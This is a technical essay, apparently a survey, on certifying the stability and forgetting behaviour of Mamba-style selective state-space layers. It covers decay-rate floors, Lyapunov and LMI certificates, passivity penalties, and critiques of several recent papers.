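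Each channel of a Mamba layer computes its own timescale. The states within a channel share that timescale but decay at different rates. In the order-book model of Humphries and Midgley, each block has 128 channels with 16 states each. They trained one version whose timescale always lies between 0.001 and 0.1, the range from which Mamba initialises its timescales, and another with Mamba's own softplus. In the bounded version, the decay rates run from 0.912 to 17.14. After one unit of accumulated time, the slowest state keeps 40 per cent of its initial gap and the fastest keeps about four parts in a hundred million.

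### When the starting state disappears

The factor e^{−λτ_t} tends to zero exactly when the accumulated time τ_t grows without limit, which positive timescales alone don't guarantee. With λ = 1 and Δ_t = 1/t, the accumulated time grows like the logarithm of t and the remaining gap is about 0.56/t, so the layer forgets its starting state, but not exponentially fast. With Δ_t = 1/t², the accumulated time never exceeds 1.65, and about 19 per cent of the initial gap never decays.

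If the timescale is at least Δ_lo > 0 at every step, then at most a fraction e^{−λΔ_lo t} of the initial gap between two trajectories remains after t steps. Without such a floor, no bound Kα^t with α < 1 holds for every sequence of timescales. For any K and α, we can choose n large enough that Kα^n < 1/2, then choose n timescales small enough that more than half of the gap remains after n steps.

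A somewhat weaker condition is enough to guarantee a rate of forgetting over long stretches. *Sessa* (Horbatko, 2026), which proposes a layer with attention inside a recurrent loop, considers Mamba layers whose *average* timescale over every relevant stretch of text is at least some c > 0. At most a fraction e^{−λcℓ} of the gap then remains after ℓ steps. For example, a layer could have timescales near zero on 99 filler tokens and a timescale of 1 on the hundredth. If this pattern repeated and λ = 1, less than 0.005 per cent of the gap would remain after 1,000 tokens.

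For a certificate, though, the average helps less than it seems to. If the input set allows any token to repeat indefinitely, it includes the sequence that repeats the token with the smallest timescale, and on that sequence the average is no better than that smallest timescale. The average condition is useful when something is known about the data. (Horbatko, who is interested in long memory, counts this condition as a failure, since it makes the influence of distant tokens fade exponentially.)

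How fast the layer is guaranteed to forget depends heavily on the size of the floor on its timescale. With λ = 1 and a timescale of 0.001 at every step, 5,000 steps accumulate a time of 5, which shrinks the gap between two different starting states to about 0.007 of its original size. With a timescale of 10⁻²¹, the shrinkage factor after 5,000 steps differs from 1 by only 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the layer forgets practically nothing. Halving the gap would take about 7 × 10²⁰ steps, or about 22 million years at a million steps a second.

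The second number is not contrived. Layer normalisation confines the inputs to a bounded set, so softplus has a floor there, but the floor can be tiny because softplus is close to an exponential for very negative arguments. At −48 it is 1.4 × 10⁻²¹. In the softplus version of their model, Humphries and Midgley could certify a smallest floor of only 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ in the first block and 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ in the second. These are lower bounds from interval arithmetic, and the model may never come near them on real data. This proof therefore can't rule out that the model remembers its starting state for millions of years, but it doesn't show that this happens. In the bounded version, the same calculation for the slowest state guarantees that at most about 1 per cent of the gap remains after 5,000 steps.

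These results assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, so a transition of 0.9991 rounds to exactly 1 and the state stops decaying. Humphries and Midgley note that this happens to the slowest transitions of their bounded version. The slowest transitions allowed by the softplus version's certified intervals round to 1 even in the 32-bit format float32. A floor must therefore be large enough to keep transitions below 1 after rounding, as well as to satisfy the proof. In bfloat16, this requires λΔ to exceed about 0.002.

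Where the transition stays below 1, forgetting also limits how much rounding error accumulates. Each step adds a small error to the state, and later steps shrink it as they do a difference in starting states. In the bounded version with float32 arithmetic, the errors add up to at most about 1,100 times the error of a single step, however long the run.

### Why the state stays in its interval

A formula for how fast a gap shrinks is more useful with a limit on how large the gap can be at the start. The weighted-average form of the exact update provides it. Let c_t = B_t u_t/λ be the target of step t, let a_t be the transition, and suppose that no target exceeds M in size. Then

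|h_t| ≤ a_t |h_{t−1}| + (1 − a_t) M, and so |h_t| − M ≤ a_t (|h_{t−1}| − M).

If the state starts between −M and M, the right-hand side is never positive and the state stays in that interval. Control theorists call such an interval *forward invariant*. If the state starts outside it, the excess over M shrinks by at least the factor a_t at each step. The continuous flow gives the same result because the velocity at h = M is −λ(M − c), which can't be positive while c is at most M.

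The proof needs no lower bound on the timescale, since a layer with a tiny timescale barely moves and so can't leave the interval. Humphries and Midgley credit Horbatko with an earlier statement for Mamba channels. They checked the proof in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

Two runs that start inside the interval are at most 2M apart, so their gap is below ε once the accumulated time exceeds ln(2M/ε)/λ. For M = 1, λ = 1 and ε = 0.01, that time is 5.3 units, which takes 5,300 steps at a timescale of 0.001 or 53 steps at 0.1.

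Interval arithmetic that bounds the transition and the weight on the target separately gives a looser interval. For timescales between Δ_lo and Δ_hi, its bound on the state is too large by a factor of

(1 − e^{−λΔ_hi}) / (1 − e^{−λΔ_lo}).

With λ = 1 and the range from 0.001 to 0.1, this is 95, which accounts for the loss from generic interval propagation on the bounded model. Lowering the minimum to 10⁻²¹ increases it to 10²⁰, while the true bound on the state remains M.

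### The released code and Mamba-3

The input term in Mamba's released code is Δ_t B_t u_t. It is also the same for two runs on the same inputs, so it cancels in the difference between their states, and everything above about forgetting still applies.

The bound on the state does change. With x = λΔ_t, this input term equals

(1 − a_t) Ψ(x) c_t, where Ψ(x) = x/(1 − e^{−x}).

The update is still a weighted average, but its target is now Ψ(x) times as large. For λ = 1, Ψ is 1.005 at a timescale of 0.01, 3.2 at a timescale of 3, and 10 at a timescale of 10. The layer therefore needs a ceiling Δ_hi on its timescale, which keeps its state within MΨ(λΔ_hi). In the order-book model's bounded range, Ψ is at most 2.1, even for the fastest state.

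With softplus, an upper bound on the timescale is far easier to get than a lower bound. Softplus is close to its argument when the argument is large and positive, but exponentially small when it is large and negative, so arguments between −48 and 48 allow timescales from about 10⁻²¹ up to 48. As the range of arguments widens, the bound on the state grows by a factor proportional to the largest argument, whereas the guaranteed rate of forgetting falls exponentially.

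Mamba-3's complex transitions also rotate the state. Rotation doesn't change lengths, so each step multiplies the length of the gap by the magnitude of the transition. The forgetting argument therefore still holds when each transition is replaced by its magnitude.

The weighted average does not survive the rotation. A half turn combined with a shrinkage to 0.9 is multiplication by −0.9, and coefficients that add up to 1 then give

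h_t = −0.9h_{t−1} + 1.9c_t.

If the targets alternate between 1 and −1, the magnitude of the state approaches 19. Working with magnitudes throughout still gives a bound on a complex state. If the magnitude of the input term never exceeds Δ_t|B_t u_t|, the magnitude of the state obeys the same inequality as in Mamba's released code, and the same bound with Ψ holds. The bound on the target must apply to |B_t u_t|/λ, where λ is the real decay rate, because the rotation makes the actual equilibrium smaller than this ratio.

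### Does stability explain robust fine-tuning?

The best-known stability theorem for Mamba is in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, by Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon. It concerns the *maximal Lyapunov exponent*, which is the long-run average rate per step, on a logarithmic scale, at which a small deviation in the state grows. A positive exponent usually indicates chaos. In a diagonal selective layer, the derivative of each state with respect to the previous one is the transition, so the exponent is −λ times the long-run average timescale for the coordinate that decays most slowly. The exponent cannot be positive, because neither λ nor the timescale is negative.

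This is the accumulated-time formula divided by t, and the division loses information. The timescales 1/t and 1/t² both average to zero over time, so both give an exponent of exactly 0, but the layer with timescale 1/t forgets its starting state, while the one with 1/t² keeps 19 per cent of it. A non-positive exponent rules out exponential growth of deviations but does not show whether the layer forgets its starting state.

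The proof uses one run's values of Δ_t, B_t and C_t for both runs. This loses no generality when the runs differ only in a single layer's starting state, but the result does not cover runs whose inputs keep differing.

In the paper's training experiments, Halloran and his co-authors fine-tuned Mamba models of 130, 370 and 790 million parameters for three epochs on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers. They trained each model once in full 32-bit precision with all weights trainable, and again with 16-bit arithmetic and LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. Then they measured how much the accuracy of the 16-bit LoRA runs differed from that of the full-precision run on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, averaging over prompts with zero, one, three and five worked examples. They did the same with two families of Transformers,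 Pythia (160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters) and OpenELM (270 and 450 million).

| Mean difference from full precision, in percentage points | Mamba | Pythia | OpenELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit format FP16 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| 16-bit format BF16 (bfloat16) | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Both Transformer families also had occasional large deviations, but Mamba had none. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* attributes this robustness to the recurrent dynamics that the theorem covers.

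The theorem can't explain why the fine-tuned models' answers stay close, because it compares two runs of one model. Fine-tuning in different ways produces two models with different weights, and hence different timescales, input matrices and readouts at every token. The theorem also holds for every set of weights the architecture can have, so it would hold even for two Mamba models whose answers differed on every exam question.

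One test in the paper is closer to the theorem because it runs pretrained models in 16-bit precision without fine-tuning, so the changes come from rounding alone. In this test, Mamba's differences from full precision were in line with those of the Transformers. If stable recurrence were the main source of robustness, one would expect Mamba to have its clearest advantage here.

The measured gap between Mamba and Pythia is also small, at 0.04 points in one format and 0.10 in the other. Language models of this size tend to score close to 25 per cent on MMLU, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing. A model that scores at chance both before and after a change of weights will show little change in accuracy, even if its internal behaviour has changed a lot.

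During training, each backward step through the recurrence multiplies the gradients by the same transitions, so the state's own recurrence can't make gradients explode. This may still make training less sensitive to rounding. Testing this would require varying the transitions while keeping the rest of the architecture the same, but comparing Mamba with Pythia and OpenELM changes nearly everything at once.

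### Decay rates and generalisation

The same decay factor appears in a generalisation bound, which limits the difference between a model's average loss on its training examples and its expected loss on new examples from the same distribution. Honarpisheh, Bozdag and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Error Analysis for Selective State-Space Models Through the Lens of Attention*, prove such a bound for one selective layer with bounded inputs and weights. The bound depends on the *spectral abscissa* s, the largest real part of any eigenvalue of the continuous-time state matrix. For a real diagonal layer, s is minus the smallest decay rate.

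The abscissa enters through the quantity

ρ = (1 + e^{p−b})^{s+η},

where p is the bias in the timescale's pre-activation, b is the most by which an input can lower that pre-activation, and η is an arbitrarily small positive number. This looks unfamiliar, but the logarithm of 1 + e^{p−b} is softplus at its lowest possible argument, which is the floor. So ρ is e^{(s+η)Δ_lo}, and apart from η it is the slowest transition in the forgetting proof, e^{−λΔ_lo}. When s is negative, one can choose η so that ρ is below 1, and the generalisation bound then approaches a finite limit as the sequence length T grows. When s is positive, the bound grows like Tρ^T.

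The finite limit can be very large because it contains the factor ρ/(1 − ρ)², which is about 1/(λΔ_lo)² for a small floor. With λ = 1 and a floor of 0.001, the factor is about a million. The bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of training sequences, so even if every other constant in it were 1, it would take more than 10¹⁴ sequences to bring the bound below the largest possible loss. A floor of 10⁻²¹ raises the factor to about 10⁴². At such floors, the bound does not depend on sequence length, but it is too large to say anything useful about the loss.

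The theory does establish a sharp difference between stable and unstable layers. The upper bound rests on Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random labels, and Honarpisheh and colleagues also prove a lower bound on this complexity. At s = 0, it grows at least in proportion to T. For positive s, it grows at least like ((1 + s)^T − 1)/s, which for s = 0.1 is about 16 at 10 tokens and about 138,000 at 100. In these cases, no refinement of the proof can remove the dependence on length if it still uses Rademacher complexity.

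The experiments used small classifiers with a single selective layer on three tasks: deciding whether a binary sequence contains more ones than zeros, judging the sentiment of IMDb film reviews, and evaluating nested arithmetic expressions from the ListOps benchmark. In the first experiment, the layers were deliberately initialised at s = 0.1. The initial loss grew exponentially with sequence length. When training succeeded, s moved towards zero, but training often failed on longer sequences. Mamba's standard parametrisation makes a positive s impossible, which prevents this particular failure in released Mamba models.

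In the second experiment, the layers started at s = 0, and Honarpisheh and colleagues repeated each run with five random seeds. The gap between training and test performance showed no consistent trend with length. On the film reviews, the gap settled after about 300 tokens, roughly the average length of a review, beyond which longer inputs add little for many reviews. These results agree with a length-independent bound but are weak evidence for it, because s = 0 is the boundary at which the lower bound still grows with T, and because a bound this loose would also have allowed much larger gaps. Training and test examples were lengthened together. The theory assumes that both sets come from the same distribution, so it does not cover running a model on sequences longer than those it saw in training.

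## Certifying transitions that are full matrices

A diagonal selective layer forgets its starting state because each coordinate decays on its own, in whatever order the inputs arrive. A full transition matrix also moves content between coordinates, and then the order matters. Suppose a layer applies one of two matrices to its state, depending on the token:

A₁ = [[0, 2], [0, 0]],  A₂ = [[0, 0], [2, 0]].

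A₁ doubles the second coordinate, writes the result into the first and clears the second. A₂ does the same in the other direction. Applying either matrix twice gives zero, so a text that repeats one token resets the state to zero within two steps. All the eigenvalues of both matrices are 0, so each matrix passes the usual stability test by the widest possible margin. But the product A₁A₂ has an eigenvalue of 4. When the two tokens alternate, the state (1, 0) becomes (0, 2) and then (4, 0), and after 20 steps its first coordinate is above a million.

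Full matrices don't cause this problem if the input changes only the timescale. For a fixed matrix A, e^{Δ₁A} e^{Δ₂A} equals e^{(Δ₁+Δ₂)A}, so the layer follows a single flow sampled at irregular times. The problem can arise when the input changes the matrix itself, as it does in delta-rule layers but not in Mamba. For parameter-varying systems in general, *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* uses common quadratic Lyapunov functions.

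### The worst growth rate over all products

The quantity that settles the matter is the *joint spectral radius*, which Gian-Carlo Rota and Gilbert Strang introduced in the early 1960s. Ahmadi, Jungers and colleagues (2011), in *Joint Spectral Radius and Path-Complete Graph Lyapunov Functions*, define it for a finite set of matrices as

ρ = lim_{k→∞} max ‖A_{σ_k} ⋯ A_{σ_2} A_{σ_1}‖^{1/k},

where the maximum runs over all sequences of k choices from the set. For a single matrix this is the ordinary spectral radius, the largest magnitude of any eigenvalue. For the pair above, the worst product of k matrices has norm 2^k, so ρ is 2. The state decays to zero under every possible sequence of transitions exactly when ρ is below 1.

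Blondel and Tsitsiklis proved that no algorithm can decide for every pair of matrices whether ρ is at most 1. They also proved that no algorithm can approximate ρ to any requested accuracy in polynomial time unless P = NP. In practice, one therefore computes lower and upper bounds on ρ. The spectral radius of any product of k matrices from the set, raised to the power 1/k, is a lower bound. For A₁A₂ this gives √4 = 2, which is the exact value of ρ. Upper bounds come from Lyapunov functions.

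### One energy function for every transition

A common quadratic Lyapunov function is a single positive definite matrix P that satisfies

A_iᵀ P A_i ⪯ α² P for every i, with α < 1,

where ⪯ means that the right side minus the left is positive semidefinite. For a chosen α this is an LMI in P, and a solver can search for the smallest α by bisection. The energy V(h) = hᵀPh then falls to at most α² of its value at each step, whichever transition the input picks. The same holds for the gap between two runs on the same inputs, so

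|h_t − h′_t| ≤ √κ α^t |h_0 − h′_0|,

where κ is the largest eigenvalue of P divided by the smallest. This is contraction at rate α, and α is also an upper bound on ρ.

The search must fail for the exploding pair. If p and r are the diagonal entries of P, A₁ lowers the energy only if r > 4p, and A₂ only if p > 4r. No positive p and r satisfy both. The search succeeds if the 2 in A₁ is changed to 4 and the 2 in A₂ to 0.1. The norm test still fails, since the new A₁ can quadruple a vector's length, but the LMI conditions become r > 16p and p > 0.01r, and P = diag(1, 40) meets both. The energy falls to at most 40 per cent of its previous value at every step, which gives α = 0.63, equal to ρ for this pair.

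A selective layer can produce infinitely many transitions, so the LMI has infinitely many conditions. Finitely many are enough if every transition is a weighted average of a few known matrices, the corners of a polytope. For a fixed P, √(hᵀPh) is a norm, and the norm of a weighted average never exceeds the largest norm among the vectors averaged. A matrix P that satisfies the LMI at the corners therefore satisfies it throughout the polytope. *A Common Lyapunov Matrix Approach to the Exponential Stability* (2026) uses the continuous-time version of this fact for systems whose matrix depends affinely on time-varying parameters. Ahmadi and colleagues also note that a finite set of matrices is stable under every sequence exactly when the set of all its weighted averages is.

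The drawback is that the number of corners doubles with each coefficient that varies independently. The polytope has about a million corners with 20 such coefficients and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ with 64.

There is also the matrix exponential to deal with. Even if the continuous-time matrix A(x) depends affinely on the selection x, the transition e^{ΔA(x)} does not. It is easier to impose the condition before discretising:

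A(x)ᵀP + P A(x) ⪯ −2δP.

This condition is linear in A(x), so checking it at the corners is enough. The selection stays constant during a step, so a step of length Δ multiplies the gap by at most e^{−δΔ} in the norm that P defines, and the accumulated-time argument holds with δ in place of λ. The argument needs the exact exponential, because the Euler step I + ΔA(x), which takes less computation, can destroy stability. For example, with A = −1 and Δ = 3, it multiplies the gap by −2.

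Omer, Wong and Zhao (2026), in *MaRK*, designed a model whose transitions stay within known bounds. They started with Hydra, a frozen language model of 111 million parameters that extends Mamba to read in both directions. They added small adapters that alter its recurrence at each stage of a diffusion process, in which the model fills in masked text step by step. A tanh keeps the logarithm of every decay rate within a fixed distance of its trained value, so only the slowest permitted decay needs to be checked. All 23 layers pass this check.

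Hydra's recurrence is diagonal, however, so P can be the identity and no solver is needed. The positive margin also depends on an assumed minimum timescale of 0.001, which softplus alone does not guarantee. One of the three adapter designs may leave its shifts unbounded, in which case the certificate does not cover it.

### Stable layers that the test rejects

The LMI is sufficient for stability but not necessary. Consider

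B₁ = 0.8 [[1, 0], [1, 0]],  B₂ = 0.8 [[0, 1], [0, −1]].

Each matrix copies one coordinate into both places, possibly with a change of sign, and shrinks it by a fifth. The larger coordinate therefore falls by at least a fifth at every step, and the layer forgets its starting state under any sequence of inputs. But no common P exists. With diagonal entries p and r and off-diagonal entry q, the two conditions require

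0.64(p + 2q + r) < p and 0.64(p − 2q + r) < r.

Adding them gives 1.28(p + r) < p + r, which is impossible.

This example is the worst possible in two dimensions. Ahmadi and colleagues report that the best α from the LMI is at most √n times ρ, where n is the size of the state, and that this bound is tight. For a state of size 16, the factor is 4, so the LMI is guaranteed to be feasible only if ρ is below 0.25. A layer with long memory has a ρ close to 1, so an infeasible LMI is not evidence that a layer is unstable.

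Checking several steps at once certifies many of the cases that a one-step test misses. For B₁ and B₂, Euclidean length shrinks over any two steps, because every product of two has norm 0.64√2, about 0.91. Using longer products brings the quadratic test arbitrarily close to the true ρ, but the number of products grows exponentially with their length. In *Flexible-Step MPC for Switched Linear Systems with No Quadratic Common Lyapunov Function*, Fürnsinn, Ebenbauer and Gharesifard (2024) similarly let the energy rise at individual steps as long as a weighted average over several steps falls. This allows them to stabilise a controlled system that has no common quadratic function.

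*Approximation of the joint spectral radius using sum of squares* (2007) replaces the quadratic energy function with a polynomial of higher degree and proves that the resulting bound on ρ is always tighter. Ahmadi and colleagues use several energy functions, one for each node of a graph, and an inequality for each arrow. The stability proof holds if every possible sequence of transitions follows some path through the graph.

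All of these take more computation than the quadratic test, which can itself take too much. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) uses solutions of Lyapunov inequalities to decide which parts of a state a model can drop. According to the paper, a single solution for all inputs of a selective layer may not exist, and finding one takes a lot of computation when the inputs have many dimensions. To reduce the computation, it proposes averaging the dynamics over the inputs and analysing the average. This may be enough for compression, but it can't certify stability. If the 2s in A₁ and A₂ become 1.5s, the average matrix is stable, with eigenvalues ±0.75, but alternating inputs still multiply the state by 2.25 every two steps.

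### Passivity with selection and drive kept apart

Zubić and Scaramuzza, whose paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in July 2026, give the most detailed treatment of selective layers along these lines. Their model runs in continuous time:

h′ = A(Δ, x)h + B(Δ, x)u,  y = C(Δ, x)h.

Here x is the selection signal and u is the driving input. A theorem that holds for every pair (x, u) also applies to Mamba, where x = u. But its hypotheses also cover many pairs that never occur in Mamba, so they may be stricter than necessary for that model.

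Most of their theorems concern *passivity*, a property from circuit theory. A system is passive if it has a storage function V(t, h) ≥ 0, a kind of stored energy, that never rises by more than the energy supplied from outside. This energy is supplied at a rate equal to the inner product of u and y. A *strictly dissipative* system also loses energy at a rate of at least β|h|², for some β > 0.

Their forgetting theorem assumes strict dissipativity for every pair (x, u), and a storage function between k₁|h|² and k₂|h|² for positive constants k₁ and k₂. Then, without driving input,

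|h(t)| ≤ √(k₂/k₁) e^{−βt/(2k₂)} |h(0)|

under every selection schedule. The proof takes only a few lines. With u = 0 the supply vanishes, so V falls at a rate of at least β|h|², which is at least (β/k₂)V. Neither B nor C enters this argument, so the hypothesis asks for more than forgetting requires.

What it asks for becomes clear in the quadratic case. Suppose that one storage function V = ½hᵀQ(t)h proves dissipativity for all selections, with β now allowed to be zero. Zubić and Scaramuzza show that, at almost every time and for every admissible x, the block matrix

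[[Q′ + QA + AᵀQ + 2βI, QB − Cᵀ], [BᵀQ − C, 0]]

must be negative semidefinite. (For complex states, the transposes become conjugate transposes.) A negative semidefinite matrix with a zero block on its diagonal must also have zeros in the blocks beside it. The condition therefore forces C(x)ᵀ = Q B(x) for every selection value. Mamba computes B_t and C_t with separately trained projections, and nothing in the architecture ties them together like this. A direct path from u to y would fill the zero block and leave room for some mismatch, but the continuous-time model has no such path.

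"Irreversible forgetting" follows from the same condition. If the storage function assigns no energy to a direction v, so that Qv = 0, then C(x)v = 0 for every x, and no selection can make v visible in the output. The rank of Q(t) can also never rise, so the number of directions without energy can never fall. This applies only when β = 0, because β > 0 requires Q(t) to be positive definite at almost every time.

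Zubić and Scaramuzza illustrate the idea with a simulation of a system that has three coordinates and no input. After 5 seconds it switches to a mode in which the third coordinate decays at rate 15 and does not reach the output. After 10 seconds it switches back, and the third coordinate stays at zero, but without input nothing could have raised it. The squared length of the state falls in both modes, so one storage function of full rank works for the whole run. The loss of rank comes from using each mode's own minimal storage function. The theorem limits what one energy function can certify. It does not imply that a Mamba layer permanently loses parts of its memory, since a later token can write to a coordinate that has decayed.

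Their input-to-state theorem is more useful for certification. It has three hypotheses:

- Q(t) lies between k₁I and k₂I and changes without jumps.
- Q′ + QA(Δ, x) + A(Δ, x)ᵀQ ⪯ −2δQ for every selection value that can occur, with δ > 0.
- The norm of B(Δ, x) never exceeds some constant M_B.

The conclusion is

|h(t)| ≤ √(k₂/k₁) e^{−δt} |h(0)| + (k₂M_B / (k₁δ)) sup|u|.

The certificate does not involve the readout C, so B and C need no special relation. With a constant Q, the condition on A is the common quadratic condition above, and checking it at the corners can cover every input.

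The theorem gives a valid but loose bound for Mamba. If t counts tokens, the timescale multiplies both A and B, so δ can be no larger than λΔ_lo while M_B grows with Δ_hi. For timescales between 0.001 and 0.1, the bound on the state is 100 times the one from the weighted-average argument. The theorem also gives no incremental gain, as the u² layer showed.

### A penalty on sampled tokens

To use the theory in training, Zubić and Scaramuzza derive a discrete version of the passivity condition. At token k the Mamba recurrence has the form h_{k+1} = F_k h_k + G_k u_k, with output y_k = C_k h_{k+1} + D_k u_k. With V = ½hᵀPh, the energy balance holds at that token, for every state and every driving input, exactly when the block matrix

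L_k = [[F_kᵀPF_k − P + 2βI, F_kᵀPG_k − F_kᵀC_kᵀ], [G_kᵀPF_k − C_kF_k, G_kᵀPG_k − C_kG_k − G_kᵀC_kᵀ − 2D_k]]

is negative semidefinite. The coefficients stay at that token's values while u_k varies, so this is a frozen-selection condition. The training penalty is the largest eigenvalue of L_k where it is positive, averaged over tokens.

They tested the penalty in SST, a forecasting model that combines a Mamba branch for long-range patterns with an attention branch for short-range ones. The seven datasets covered electricity transformers (four sets), weather, electricity use and road traffic. The model took 672 past time steps as input and forecast the next 96, 192, 336 or 720, for a total of 28 combinations of dataset and horizon. They ran each variant with three random seeds. The main runs used β = 0.001 and a penalty weight of 0.01. One variant fixed P as the identity, and another learned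 a diagonal P.

| | No penalty | Penalty, P = identity | Penalty, learned diagonal P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, clean inputs | 0.385804 | 0.385815 | 0.385815 |
| Mean violation, clean inputs | 0.035824 | 0.002882 | 0.002877 |
| Largest eigenvalue, clean inputs | 2.6012 | 1.8972 | 1.8975 |
| Mean squared error, corrupted inputs | 0.70808 | 0.70809 | 0.70809 |
| Mean violation, corrupted inputs | 0.02345 | 0.00512 | 0.00512 |

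The penalty cut the mean violation by about 92 per cent and reduced the violation in all 28 combinations. It never raised the clean error by more than 0.018 per cent. A penalty weight ten times smaller still cut the violation by 79 per cent. The learned diagonal P outperformed the identity in all 28 pairs, but only by 0.10 to 0.33 per cent, and its largest eigenvalue was marginally higher. The entries of P stayed close to 1, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer it.

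Mamba's transition F_k is diagonal with entries below 1, so with P as the identity, the upper left block of L_k can never have an eigenvalue above 2β = 0.002. These violations, with eigenvalues of 1.9 or 2.6, must therefore involve the blocks that contain G_k, C_k and D_k, which describe the exchange of energy between input and output. The penalty mainly changes that exchange, and the effect of the layer's starting state would fade even without the penalty.

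Zubić and Scaramuzza corrupted the test inputs with noise, spikes, gaps, changes of amplitude or a stretch of repeated last values. The violation fell and the states became slightly smaller, but the forecasting error was the same to four decimal places. They suggest this is because the rest of the network absorbs much of the effect and the model never saw corrupted data in training. The Mamba branch also had an average weight of only about 0.31 in the mixture. A more basic reason not to expect an improvement is that passivity limits the energy within one run, whereas robustness to corruption depends on how far two runs with different inputs drift apart.

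A smaller experiment in the same paper tests the penalty on a layer with full matrices, where the theory is more useful. The state has two coordinates, and the transition matrix is A_base + tanh(x)A_sel, where A_base and A_sel are learned. On a tracking task, the penalty reduced the largest state norm from 18.4 to 1.9 and the largest violation from 3.51 to 0.003. The tracking error rose by about 11 per cent, from 0.073 to 0.081. A proof for every input would have been easy to obtain here. Since tanh(x) lies between −1 and 1, every transition lies between A_base + A_sel and A_base − A_sel, so a common P for those two matrices would have certified forgetting.

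### From sampled tokens to every admissible input

A small average violation does not show that the LMI holds at every sampled token. In the forecasting experiment, the largest eigenvalue was still 1.90 after training, so the condition failed for some tokens that the model processed. Zubić and Scaramuzza describe the result as a substantial reduction in violation and do not claim certified passivity. An auditor should therefore ask for the maximum violation before considering the mean.

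Even if the maximum is negative on every sampled token, tokens outside the sample may still violate the condition. If the sample is random and P was fixed beforehand, finding no violations in a million tokens gives 95 per cent confidence that at most about three in a million violate it. This bound holds only for data from the same distribution, so it does not cover an attacker who finds a rare token that violates the condition and repeats it, or alternates two such tokens.

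*Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox for optimisation with sampled constraints, includes an easy example in which the gap between the sampled values and the full range can be closed. The system is x′ = A(δ)x, where A(δ) has rows (0, 1) and (−2 + 0.3δ, −1 + 0.1δ) and δ lies between −0.22 and 1. The toolbox searches for a common P at sampled values of δ, with an allowance for violations. But because A(δ) is affine in δ, it is enough to check the two end points. The matrix P with rows (2.17, 0.3) and (0.3, 1) satisfies the strict Lyapunov inequality at both, and therefore for every δ in between.

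When the dependence is not affine, a proof can use a grid and a limit on how fast the LMI's matrix changes between grid points. The condition holds for every input if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is at most −m at each grid point, every input lies within distance r of a grid point, the matrix changes by at most K per unit of distance, and Kr ≤ m. This works for one or two selection coefficients, but with ten grid values for each of 64 inputs, the grid has 10⁶⁴ points. For larger layers, it is more practical to enclose all transitions in a box with interval arithmetic and check P on that box, although the box may include transitions the layer can't produce.

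An auditor should expect the developer to provide the set of admissible inputs, the enclosure of the transitions and the matrix P. Checking P is much easier than finding it. The auditor confirms that P is positive definite and that the inequality holds at each corner of the enclosure, by a margin larger than the solver's tolerance and the rounding error. The auditor can also quickly test the enclosure with random admissible inputs, because a single transition outside it shows that the proof does not cover the model. A list of tokens at which the inequality held does not certify stability for other inputs.

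The auditor can also search for counterexamples. The largest eigenvalue of the LMI's matrix is differentiable almost everywhere, so the auditor can look for a violation by gradient ascent over the admissible inputs, starting from the worst sampled tokens. A violation refutes the proof that uses this P, but the layer may still be stable. To disprove stability, the auditor can multiply transitions and compute the spectral radius of the product. If it is 1 or more, repeating that sequence of inputs keeps some part of the state from decaying, so no other P or other kind of Lyapunov function can prove stability. Products that differ only by a cyclic shift have the same eigenvalues, so testing every sequence of four drawn from 50 transitions takes about 1.6 million checks instead of 6.25 million. In a deep model, the auditor must also find tokens that make the earlier layers produce those inputs.

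Developers sometimes fall back on a runtime check. *Can a Dynamic Internal Field Govern a Transformer's Cognition?* (2026) proposes a dynamical system that regulates a Transformer's computation. Its appendix reports that no single matrix P covers all the system's configurations. Under the P found for one part of the system, a transition in the larger set can stretch the state by a factor of 1.57. The paper concludes that training, not the declared parameter limits, keeps the model away from the bad configurations, and it relies on a runtime check instead.

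That check computes the spectral radius of the current transition, which, as acknowledged in the appendix, does not determine whether products of transitions are stable. For A₁ and A₂, it would return 0, the best possible score, at every step while the state grew without bound. A sounder monitor fixes P in advance and measures the most each transition can stretch the state in the norm that P defines. The product of these stretch factors, times √κ, bounds how much of the starting gap remains in that run, even if a few of the factors exceed 1.

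## Bounding how far a changed input moves a selective layer

A robustness claim has to compare runs with different inputs. In a selective layer, changing the input changes both the target the state moves towards and the speed at which it moves, and the change in speed is harder to bound. Proofs of forgetting don't face this problem because they compare runs with the same inputs, and therefore the same transitions.

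### Three sources of the gap

Take one scalar state of a diagonal layer with the exact zero-order hold. Each step replaces the state by a_t h_{t−1} + (1 − a_t)c_t, a weighted average of its old value and the target c_t = B_t u_t/λ, where a_t = e^{−λΔ_t}. The factor 1 − a_t is the *input weight*. With a tilde on every quantity of the second run, subtracting one update from the other gives

h_t − h̃_t = a_t (h_{t−1} − h̃_{t−1}) + (1 − a_t)(c_t − c̃_t) + (a_t − ã_t)(h̃_{t−1} − c̃_t).

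The first term is the gap from the previous step, which the transition shrinks. The second is the change in target, scaled by the input weight. The third comes from the change in timescale and is proportional to the distance between the stored state and the target.

Suppose that λ = 1 and that both runs have state 1 and target −1. If the timescale is 0.1 in one run and 0.11 in the other, the transitions are 0.905 and 0.896, and the new states differ by 0.018. The first two terms are zero, so the whole difference comes from the third. If the stored state had equalled the target, the third term would be zero too, because the state would stay at the target whatever the timescale.

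Layers with fixed weights have no such term. In an ordinary recurrent network, for example, a changed input moves the next state by at most ‖U‖ times the change, regardless of the current state. In a selective layer the effect depends on the stored state, so the proof needs a bound M on that state. The weighted-average argument gives this bound when no target exceeds M. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* freezes the selection, which leaves out the third term.

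### An early claim that errors explode

Before anyone had bounded this term, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) argued in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* that input-dependent layers may suffer an "error explosion". They bounded the expected squared change in a layer's output when an attacker perturbs its input. For fixed layers, the bound is fixed for a given sequence length. For Mamba, they concluded that it could become almost infinite, because the formula for the discretised input matrix contains (ΔA)⁻¹, which grows without limit as the timescale Δ goes to zero.

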